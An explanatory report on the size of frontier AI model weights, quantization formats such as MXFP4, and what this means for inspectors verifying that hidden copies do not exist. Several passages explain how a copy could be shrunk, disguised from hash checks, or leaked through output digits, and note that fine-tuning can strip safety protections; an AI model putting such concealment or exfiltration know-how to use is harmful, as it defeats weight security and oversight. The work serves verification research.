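# The size of frontier AI model weights, and how easily they can be compressed, moved and hidden

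## What model weights are and why their size matters for arms control

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, which makes weights a matter for arms control. An agreement might forbid a state or company from keeping, copying or passing on a certain model, and inspectors would then have to judge whether a hidden copy exists. The difficulty of doing so depends partly on the size of the files. Concern is greatest for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

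### How training sets the numbers

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons that pass numbers forward to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. "Parameter" is a slightly broader term that, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, also covers biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. Most people in the field call weights and biases together "the weights".

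Training sets these values; developers do not choose them by hand. Developers design the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and operations, and write it into code. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule, describes the model's outputs before training as "largely meaningless". Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program measures the prediction's error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction.

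If a weight is 0.50 and the error rises at a rate of 2 per unit increase in that weight, a program using a step size of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 × 2 and stores 0.48. It does the same for all the other weights, then repeats the procedure on new text. For a leading model, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) built for this arithmetic. Later stages adjust the weights for particular uses. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer has a finished set of files.

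### Bits, bytes and a small example

A computer stores a weight as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, with eight bits to a byte. The number format determines how many bits each weight gets and what they mean. BF16, a format common in training, uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the magnitude and seven for the digits. It can express very large and very small numbers, but only to two or three significant figures.

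A layer in which each of 1,000 neurons connects to each of 1,000 others has one million weights. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so the layer occupies 2,000,000 bytes, roughly the size of a photograph from a phone. At 4 bits, two weights fit in one byte and the layer shrinks to 500,000 bytes. The layer still has a million weights, but each is stored as one of only 16 possible patterns instead of 65,536, so it has to be rounded to the nearest available value. This rounding is called quantization. Practical 4-bit formats use slightly more space to reduce the rounding error. MXFP4 attaches a shared 8-bit scale to every block of 32 weights, which adds 31,250 bytes to this layer and brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

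So a parameter count alone does not fix the size of a file. The rule is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

and by it a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits takes up two terabytes (TB), a terabyte being 10^12 bytes.

In a mixture of experts, a common model design, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For example, the layer above could be replaced with eight layers of the same size and a small router that picks two of them for each token. The computer would then use two million weights per token, but the file would have to hold all eight million (16 megabytes at 16 bits) because the next token may go to a different pair. Developers often publish both an "active" and a "total" parameter count. The two are easy to mix up, and someone who has to store, carry or hide the model needs the total.

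During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are sets of files that hold a model's weights at one moment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on how customers could check training that a provider carries out for them, distinguishes between the model's parameters and the optimizer state, both of which training produces at each step. The optimizer state is a running record that the training program uses to adjust the parameters. With AdamW, a widely used method, it adds two numbers for every weight. A developer needs both the parameters and the optimizer state to resume training, but someone who only wants to run the model can leave out the optimizer state, which is the bulkier part. A long training run may leave many checkpoints, and the late ones can be nearly as capable as the finished model, so an inspector would have to ask about more than one set of files.

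A checkpoint is otherwise an ordinary computer file, like a spreadsheet or a film. To copy it, a computer reads the bits and writes the same pattern somewhere else. The original does not change, and the copy works exactly as well.

### What the holder of the weights has

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names three components from which developers build a model: data, algorithms and compute, meaning the hardware that does the calculations. The weights are the result of combining all three, and most of the expense goes into producing them. RAND estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years of computation to train, and cites a reported cost of $78 million and rumours of more than 10 TB of training data. By contrast, it estimates that running a model on a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent. Prices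 have changed since, but a copy is worth hiding because using a model costs so much less than making one.

According to RAND, someone who holds a model's weights needs only two more things to use it: the architecture and enough computing power. The architecture is a weak barrier because it is a small amount of information, many employees have to know it, and an outsider might infer it from the weights. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 array of weights reveals how many neurons are on either side of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise noted that basic architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered. Chips are a much more serious obstacle. The holder can't run the model without them, but can store the weights until chips are available.

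With both in place, the holder can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. The holder can also train it further on a modest amount of new data, and people have used such fine-tuning to remove safety protections. The weights do not include the training data, or the software and staff that produced them, so having them is not enough to build the model's successor. They also do not include the rest of the product that customers use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, filters and web access. A competent team could probably rebuild much of the rest of such a system, so its absence would inconvenience them but offer little protection.

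### What an inspector would have to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. One possible rule about weights is a ban on transferring them, which has a loose precedent in US law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for some trusted recipients. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that the Bureau would not enforce it.

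A ban on keeping a model is harder to check. If a state agrees to delete one, inspectors can visit the declared data centre and watch operators wipe every disk, but this only confirms that those disks were wiped. An engineer could have copied the model the year before, and there might be no evidence of it in the building.

Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but showing that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. Inspectors base their checks on what the state has declared, search in parallel for omissions and inconsistencies, and count any necessary input that exists in a known, finite quantity. The more of that input the declared activities use up, the less remains for secret ones. Counting works fairly well for computer chips but not for weights, because there is no fixed stock of copies,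 and Harack and colleagues judge it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that data has not been copied.

Harack and colleagues propose a partial answer, a "digital perimeter" around a data centre that no data can cross unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart make a similar proposal for checking how a state uses a deployed model, which requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then monitoring that centre closely. Both proposals try to stop copies from getting out instead of searching for them. They can only work once the boundary is in place, and Harack and colleagues warn that an operator might still smuggle information out in the least significant digits of ordinary outputs.

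AI agreements may still be verifiable. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing on military uses of AI, consider verification challenging for any software-based capability but achievable in some cases. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules about computations in data centres after a few years of serious effort. This optimism concerns activity on hardware and largely does not extend to a stored file that nobody is running.

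### Three properties behind "easy to hide"

Concealability here means how hard it is for an inspector to find an item or to confirm that none is hidden. People often say weights are easy to conceal because they are "just data", which lumps together their small size, lack of a detectable signature, and ease of copying.

The size of a model's weights determines what can carry them, how long they take to send over a network, and how many places an inspector would have to search. Compression can reduce that size. RAND assumes that frontier models run to terabytes and will grow, and expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

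By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) acknowledges that the files are huge but calls copying them trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Both views can be right. Size helps a defender who measures all the data leaving the building, but it does little against an insider whose transfers nobody measures, or a government that controls the building and wants an extra copy.

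A signature is anything that instruments can detect from outside, such as the radiation from plutonium. A drive full of weights has no signature that distinguishes it from a drive full of films, which looks and weighs the same. Opening the drive may not identify the weights either, since well-encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data. An inspector who obtains readable files can compare their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with that of the declared model. But changing a single bit produces a different hash, so a copy with each weight rounded to 4 bits would not match, and the inspector would have to compare the numbers themselves or run the model. Weights are easier to detect when in use, because running a large model takes accelerators and electricity.

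Copying undermines the bookkeeping. Material accountancy, the practice of checking measured stocks of a material against records of what people made, moved and used, works because a kilogram taken from a store leaves the store a kilogram short. A copied file leaves no shortage. For the same reason, a clean public record is weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a careful thief would leave the owner with everything the owner had before. (RAND does count at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The two accounts are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access is not a theft.)

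The three properties can vary separately. A model a hundred times larger than today's would need more drives and longer transfers, so a border guard or a network monitor would be more likely to notice it. It could still be copied perfectly and would still give off nothing in storage.

### Why the question concerns closed models

Everything above assumes that the developer has kept the weights private. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can publish private weights at any time but cannot make them private again, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight releases. RAND sees no value in securing any particular copy once there are copies on computers around the world. An agreement could still restrict what people do with a published model, but inspectors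 would have no secret copy to look for.

The American export rule followed the same logic. It exempted open-weight models and, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg points out, closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each release of a more powerful open model would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. If that continues, a state that secretly keeps a copy of a closed model will not have an advantage for long, because others will soon be able to download a model that matches it. If an agreement also stopped new open releases, the hidden copy would keep its lead for as long as the agreement held.

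Open-weight models are also useful to the inspector because anyone can download one and see how large its files are, whereas developers of closed models seldom disclose how large their models are.

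## How many bytes a frontier model occupies

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Anyone can check this formula against the download size of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the result is only a guess because the parameter count is a guess.

### Kimi K3, worked through

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The explainer *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* by 腾讯科技 (Tencent's technology news desk) gives the more exact count of 2.78 trillion, and works out that one copy at BF16 needs about 5.56 TB. Storing every parameter in MXFP4 instead, at 4.25 bits each, would take

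2.78 × 10^12 × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.48 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.48 TB. The actual download is 1.56 TB, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 80 GB more than the formula gives.

The difference arises because Moonshot stored K3's weights in more than one format. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and most of its parameters are in its "routed experts", the sub-networks that its router chooses between. A model card on Hugging Face, where most developers post open weights, describes these experts as MXFP4. The Hugging Face page for *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a smaller version of the model, shows that the original has its first layer and its attention weights (the part that relates tokens to one another) in BF16.

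Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives enough dimensions to check this. K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 routed experts each. An expert of this type usually consists of three matrices, here 3,584 by 3,072, which makes about 33 million parameters per expert. The routed experts therefore total about 2.72 trillion parameters (92 × 896 × 33 million). The rest of the model, including attention, the first layer and two shared experts that every token passes through, has only about 57 billion.

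The routed experts take 1.446 TB at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the rest of the model takes 0.115 TB at 16 bits. The total is 1.56 TB, which matches the download. The 16-bit parameters are 2% of K3's parameters but take up 7% of its bytes, and the whole file averages 4.5 bits per parameter. Developers tend to leave these parameters at 16 bits because every token goes through them, so rounding errors there do more damage, and because there are too few of them for rounding to save much space.

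Using the active parameter count instead of the total causes a far larger error than ignoring the 16-bit layers. For K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, the formula gives 0.06 TB at MXFP4, less than a twentieth of the real size.

### Other large models since 2025

Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December in several formats, which allows a second check. TrustList's *Ergo* (2026) lists 1.1 trillion parameters and three downloads: 2.22 TB in BF16, 1.17 TB in MXFP8 (the 8-bit counterpart of MXFP4, at 8.25 bits per parameter) and 626 GB in MXFP4. The BF16 file implies 1.11 trillion parameters. At that count, a pure MXFP4 file would be 590 GB and a pure MXFP8 file 1.14 TB, so both actual files are slightly larger than expected. If 16-bit layers explain the excess, each file implies roughly 25 billion parameters at 16 bits, again about 2% of the model. This agreement suggests that K3's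 layout is not unique to Moonshot.

Ergo also shows that the same model can take up different amounts of storage. Its BF16 version needs more space than K3, even though K3 has two and a half times as many parameters. An inspector who knew only that a model had 1.1 trillion parameters would have to allow for files of between 0.6 and 2.2 TB, before considering further compression.

Sizes can also be confusing because some are given in GiB and others in gigabytes. Raschka reports in *nemotron 3 ultra latent moe* that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and a 4-bit checkpoint of about 330 GiB. A GiB is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte, so the file is about 354 GB. A TiB is about 10% more than a terabyte. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores a shared 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, while MXFP4 stores one for every 32, so NVFP4 takes at least 4.5 bits per parameter,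 compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3, has a trillion parameters and takes up 1.09 TB at 8 bits, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2*. Moonshot had moved its official release to 4 bits by K2.6, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*. The French company Mistral published its 675-billion-parameter Large 3 in FP8, an 8-bit format. Its successor, Large 4, has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral released the Large 4 weights in October 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max within days of K3's announcement.

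Sizes marked "calc." in the table come from the formula. Where a calculated size is a range, the lower end assumes 4.5 bits per parameter (the average for both K3 and the smallest Ergo file) and the upper end assumes BF16.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Format | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion | 8-bit | 1.09 TB | 8.7 |
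| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | FP8 | 0.68 TB (calc.) | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion | 4-bit | 0.6 TB (calc.) | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | NVFP4 | 0.35 TB | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4-bit to BF16 | 0.9–3.2 TB (calc.) | 4.5–16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4, some BF16 | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |
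| Qwen3.8-Max (preview) | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | – | 4-bit to BF16 | 1.4–4.8 TB (calc.) | 4.5–16 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.0 trillion | 49 billion | 4-bit to BF16 | 0.6–2.0 TB (calc.) | 4.5–16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | as K3 | 1.56 TB (calc.) | 4.5 |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | MXFP4 | 0.63 TB | 4.5 |
| | | | | MXFP8 | 1.17 TB | 8.4 |
| | | | | BF16 | 2.22 TB | 16 |

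Parameter counts have grown much faster than file sizes. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, or 6 GB at 32 bits each. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, or 350 GB at 16 bits each. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but takes only four and a half times the space. Between K2 and K3, Moonshot raised the number of routed experts per layer from 384 to 896 and the number of layers from 61 to 93. The parameter count nearly tripled, but the download grew by only about 40%.

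Developers have already used up most of the saving from storing each weight in fewer bits. They went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, and each halving offset a doubling of the parameter count. At 4.5 bits, they can perhaps halve the size once more before each weight can take hardly any distinct values. If parameter counts keep rising, file sizes will probably start to grow at closer to the same rate.

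### What outsiders can tell about closed models

Amazon published Ergo's parameter count but does not publish any for its closed Nova models. For Nova Pro, labindex gives an outside estimate of about 90 billion parameters, by Alan D. Thompson of LifeArchitect.ai. Such estimates rest on indirect clues such as a model's price, speed, test scores and training compute. Open-weight models, whose sizes are known, show how misleading these clues can be.

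Price should reflect size to some degree, because a model with more active parameters needs more arithmetic per token. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters, and most providers charge $15 for K3. If price rose in proportion to active parameters, K3 would have 275 billion, but it has 104 billion. Prices also include a profit margin or a subsidy, which outsiders do not see.

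Speed is a clue to a model's size because a chip has to read the active weights from its memory to produce each token, and it can read a limited number of bytes per second. But speed also depends on how many chips share the work and how many users each chip serves at once, which the operator chooses. Amazon offers Ergo at over 400 tokens per second and has previewed a turbo mode that reaches 2,200. An outsider who timed both could mistake them for two models of very different sizes.

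Test scores don't reliably indicate a model's size either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. The two models have the same number of parameters, but K3.1 Pro scores 61.2% on the company's test of long programming tasks, against 55.95% for K3.

Price and speed also depend mainly on active parameters, but the file has to hold every parameter. Across the models in the table, the ratio of total to active parameters runs from 10 (Nemotron 3 Ultra) to 33 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Even if an outsider knew that a closed model had exactly 100 billion active parameters, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 3.3 trillion. At 4.5 to 16 bits per parameter, the file could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 6.5 TB.

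### Why training compute does not fix file size

Estimates most often start from training computation, partly because laws use it as a threshold. Outsiders calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs for roughly two months. If each GPU sustained 10^15 operations per second, well below its peak, the total was about 2 × 10^25 operations.

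A standard approximation links this to the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six in the formula consists of two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. By this formula, 2 × 10^25 operations are enough to train Large 4's 49 billion active parameters on about 70 trillion tokens, or a model with 490 billion parameters, all of them active, on 7 trillion tokens. At BF16, Large 4 takes up 2 TB and the other model half that. Compute limits the product of active parameters and tokens, but the formula doesn't include the total number of parameters or the number of bits used to store them.

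Estimating parameters from compute therefore requires assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters. Under an old rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations correspond to a model with about 0.9 trillion active parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. The parameter estimate grows with the square root of compute, so overestimating compute tenfold makes it about three times too high.

This kind of error seems to have been common. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation involved, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. The forum post *backslashN's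 Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that, given the word "most", the largest Claude models could have used more.

The disclosure is a reason to lower any size estimate derived from a high compute figure, though it does not show by how much. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms. A developer with better algorithms could train a model of the same size on fewer tokens, or activate a smaller share of its parameters, and either would reduce compute without making the file smaller. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, includes the company's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well successive models predict text before post-training, but it does not reveal file sizes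 either.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by adding a large amount of compute to K3, but the parameter count stayed the same.

### A range for closed frontier models

Today's closed frontier models plausibly have 1 to 10 trillion parameters. At 4.5 to 8 bits per parameter, the files a developer uses to serve such a model would take up roughly 0.6 to 10 TB. A 16-bit copy would take up 2 to 20 TB.

The lower end of the range comes from the best open-weight models, which have between 1 and 3 trillion parameters and are not far behind the best closed models. In Amazon's comparison on DeepSWE, a public programming test, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. But on Amazon's unpublished software tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and K3.1 Pro 58.6%. The closed models' lead on those tasks may come from size, better training or both. A closed model could have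 fewer than a trillion parameters, but a developer with more chips than Moonshot has little reason to build its best model much smaller than Moonshot's.

The upper end is a judgement. Anthropic's figure does not exclude it, because a 10-trillion-parameter model that activated one parameter in 30 for each token could train on 50 trillion tokens within 10^26 operations. The cost of serving is a stronger constraint, because all of the weights have to sit in fast memory, and 10 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 TB even at 4.5 bits each. A laboratory might accept that cost for a model it uses internally or sells at a high price, so unreleased models could well be larger than the ones customers use.

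RAND's assumption that frontier models occupy terabytes fits most of this range. The lower end matters more to an inspector, because a search designed to find 10 TB of data could miss a 0.6 TB model.

### Training state and add-ons

A training run handles far more data than the finished model contains. 腾讯科技 puts the total for a model like K3 at tens of terabytes. A common arrangement for 16-bit training shows where they come from. For each parameter, the training program holds:

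- a working copy of the weight (2 bytes)
- a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the next adjustment (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes)
- the two running values of the AdamW optimizer (8 bytes)

The program keeps the precise copy because BF16 is too coarse for small adjustments. Just above 0.50, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart, so an increase of 0.001 would be rounded away, however many times the program repeated it. Altogether this comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 44 TB for a model with K3's 2.78 trillion parameters. The program also needs memory for intermediate results and for data moving between chips. Moonshot's total may differ, since some optimizers keep only one running value per weight.

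Much of this is never saved to disk, because the program recalculates the gradients at every step and can recreate the working copy from the precise one. A resumable checkpoint therefore takes 12 bytes per parameter (the precise weights and the optimizer values). At K3's size, that is 33 TB for one checkpoint and 330 TB for ten. Dropping the optimizer values and rounding the weights to BF16 leaves 5.56 TB. The published K3 is smaller still, at less than a twentieth the size of one resumable checkpoint. Moonshot prepared the model for 4-bit storage by simulating the rounding during post-training.

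The amount of data a developer stores is a poor guide to how much someone would have to hide. A laboratory may keep hundreds of terabytes of checkpoints for ordinary reasons, but it could delete nearly all of them and still have a working model.

Fine-tuning can produce a file much smaller than the full model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, which has 51 million weights, the thin ones might be 7,168 by 16 and 16 by 7,168, with about 229,000 weights in total, less than half a percent of the original. Corrections to four matrices of this size in each of 93 layers would have 85 million weights and occupy 170 MB at 16 bits per weight, about one nine-thousandth of the K3 download.

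Such an add-on is useless without the model it was trained for. But if that model is open-weight, anyone can download it, so the owner would have to keep only the 170 MB secret.

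## How quantization shrinks the weights

Moonshot fits Kimi K3 into 1.56 TB by storing most of its parameters at 4.25 bits each. Practical 4-bit formats split the weights into short blocks and scale the 16 available values to fit each block, because weights in one part of a model can be many times larger than those in another. If the whole model shared the same 16 values, spacing them widely enough for the large weights would round most of the small ones to zero.

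### Rounding one block by hand

Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, set out the MXFP4 standard for a group of seven technology companies. An MXFP4 code has four bits: one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It can express 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of these. (Zero has two codes, so the 16 codes give 15 different values.) Each block of 32 weights shares one scale, which is always a power of two. To store a block, a program takes four steps:

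1. It finds the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and rounds it down to a power of two.
2. It divides that power of two by 4, the largest power of two among the allowed values. The result is the scale.
3. It divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest allowed value. Anything above 6 becomes 6.
4. It stores the 32 codes and the scale.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.090. The largest power of two below it is 0.0625. The scale is a quarter of that, 0.015625 or 1/64, so dividing by the scale means multiplying by 64. The table shows what happens to eight of the 32 weights.

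| Original weight | Divided by scale | Nearest allowed value | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0111 | 0.0938 | +0.0038 |
| 0.077 | 4.93 | 4 | 0110 | 0.0625 | −0.0145 |
| −0.052 | −3.33 | −3 | 1101 | −0.0469 | +0.0051 |
| 0.031 | 1.98 | 2 | 0100 | 0.0313 | +0.0003 |
| −0.019 | −1.22 | −1 | 1010 | −0.0156 | +0.0034 |
| 0.012 | 0.77 | 1 | 0010 | 0.0156 | +0.0036 |
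| −0.007 | −0.45 | −0.5 | 1001 | −0.0078 | −0.0008 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | −0.0030 |

To run the model, the chip multiplies each stored value by the scale to approximate the original weight. The weight of 0.077 has the largest absolute error, coming out 19% too small because MXFP4 has no value between 4 and 6. The smallest weight becomes zero. Across all eight weights, the typical error (the root mean square) is 12% of the typical weight.

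The 32 codes take 128 bits and the scale takes 8, so the block takes 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per parameter. In BF16 the same block would take 512 bits, 3.8 times as many.

Longer blocks would spread the bits used for the scale over more weights, but each outlier would also affect more weights. If one of the other 24 weights in this block were 0.9, the scale would rise to 0.125. Five of the eight weights in the table would then round to zero, and the other three would become 0.0625 or −0.0625. Nvidia's NVFP4 reduces this risk by using smaller blocks of 16, and it also allows scales other than powers of two. *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for training models in these formats, notes that MXFP4's larger blocks and coarser scales can make quality harder to preserve. However, MXFP4's power-of-two scales make it simpler to restore a weight, which takes only a shift of its exponent.

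A 12% error in the weights doesn't necessarily ruin a model's output, because the rounding errors partly cancel. A neuron adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so the error in its output is the sum of each weight's rounding error times its input. Some of these terms are positive and some are negative. The remaining error changes the model's choice of next token only if it is large enough to push a different token into first place.

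### Rounding after training

The simplest way to quantize a model, called post-training quantization, is to train it as usual and then round the finished weights. *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a Hugging Face page by GrEarl, reports converting all of K3 to a roughly 2-bit format in 38.5 minutes of GPU work, at an estimated cost of $7.66. Anyone who can copy a model can afford to shrink it, so an inspector cannot assume that a hidden copy is as large as the declared one.

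Plain rounding hurts some models much more than others. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested MXFP4 on a range of older networks, rounding both the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model runs. ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 77.4% accuracy to 42.4%. MobileNet v2, a much smaller classifier, fell from 72.1% to 0.25%. GPT-3 held up better, falling from 75.5% to 62.3% on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. With 6-bit activations and 4-bit weights, it scored 75.4%, so nearly all the damage on that test came from the activations. Activations aren't stored in the file, so someone who wants a small file can leave them at high precision. On a set of law questions, however, GPT-3 dropped from 50% to 35% even with 6-bit activations, although that test was small and its margin of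 error was almost 5 points.

Better methods round more carefully. Some first run sample text through the model to find which weights receive large inputs, because rounding errors matter more there. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error so far. Other methods mix the numbers in a block before rounding, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours, and reverse the mixing afterwards. *KBBQ* (2026) tested a method of this kind on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in both MXFP4 and NVFP4. The method beat plain rounding in all eight cases, by 0.5 to 7.1 points, with the largest gain in MXFP4. *ReQAT* (2026) found that 4-bit activations needed such mixing in MXFP4 but not in NVFP4.

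### Training with the rounding in place

In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounded values. At each step, the training program rounds a copy of the precise weights to 4 bits, runs the model on that copy, measures the error in the output and adjusts the precise weights.

Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. But a slight change usually leaves the rounded weight the same, so the calculated effect is zero and the weight would never change. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a model trained in MXFP4, describes the usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, which calculates the adjustments as if the rounding had not happened.

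The weight of 0.012 in the table, for example, rounds to 0.0156. If a smaller value would reduce the error, the program might subtract 0.0001 from the precise copy at each step. The rounded weight stays the same for the first two steps. At the third, the precise copy reaches 0.0117, just below the midpoint between 0.0078 and 0.0156, so the rounded weight drops to 0.0078. The other weights keep adjusting to whichever rounded value it takes, and over many steps the model settles into a set of rounded weights that work well together.

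Training with MXFP4 rounding recovered much of the accuracy that the same image classifiers had lost. After a few passes of training, ResNet-50 rose from 42.4% to 74.9%, within 3 points of the original, compared with 70.0% for a careful rounding method without training. MobileNet v2 rose from 0.25% to 65.4% with training and to 18.9% with the rounding method alone. For language models, the remaining gap can be very small. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, tested a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B that Google had made by quantization-aware training. It scored 67.07% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 67.15% for the BF16 model.

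### Why developers release 4-bit originals

Until recently, developers usually released a model in 16 bits and other people made the smaller versions. In August 2025, OpenAI instead released gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter model, with its expert weights already in MXFP4. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets the model fit on a single 80 GB GPU. The checkpoint is 65 GB, or 4.5 bits per parameter, the same average as K3. In BF16 it would need about 234 GB and at least three such GPUs.

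Reinforcement learning was another reason to round the weights during training. In this stage, the model attempts many tasks, and the training program adjusts its weights to favor whatever led to success. *InfiX-V1* attributes most of the cost to generating the attempts, which is faster with 4-bit weights. But if a 4-bit model generates the attempts and the program adjusts a 16-bit one, the two models assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which makes the adjustments less accurate. Rounding the weights in both models reduces this mismatch. It also avoids a loss of quality when the model is deployed. Moonshot AI trained K3 this way starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, so the company's published test scores are those of the 4-bit model.

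For someone who wants to hide a copy, this removes the easiest saving, the reduction of almost three quarters from converting 16-bit weights to 4-bit. Unsloth's compressed versions of K3 include files labelled "Q8" and "Q4", which for a 16-bit model would be about a half and a quarter of the original size. Unsloth reports that for K3 they take up 1.56 TB and 1.51 TB. Its smallest version of K3 is 62% smaller than the original, compared with 89% for Qwen3.8-27B, which starts from 16 bits.

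Halving again, from 4 bits to 2, also does more damage than the previous halving. Two bits allow only four values. If these are spread evenly from −0.052 to 0.090, rounding the same eight weights gives a typical error of 22%, up from 12% at 4 bits. The weight of 0.012 becomes −0.005, which has the wrong sign. *MxMoE* (2025) measured the effect on mixture-of-experts models that started at 16 bits. In one case, the average score over seven short tests fell from 77.5% at 3.25 bits per weight to 67.9% at 2.25 bits, even though the method was designed for such models and allocated its bits where they helped most.

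### More bits for sensitive layers

Like the original K3, most small versions use mixed precision, which gives some parts of the model more bits per parameter than others. The routed experts hold nearly all the parameters, so using extra bits for the other parts adds little to the model's size.

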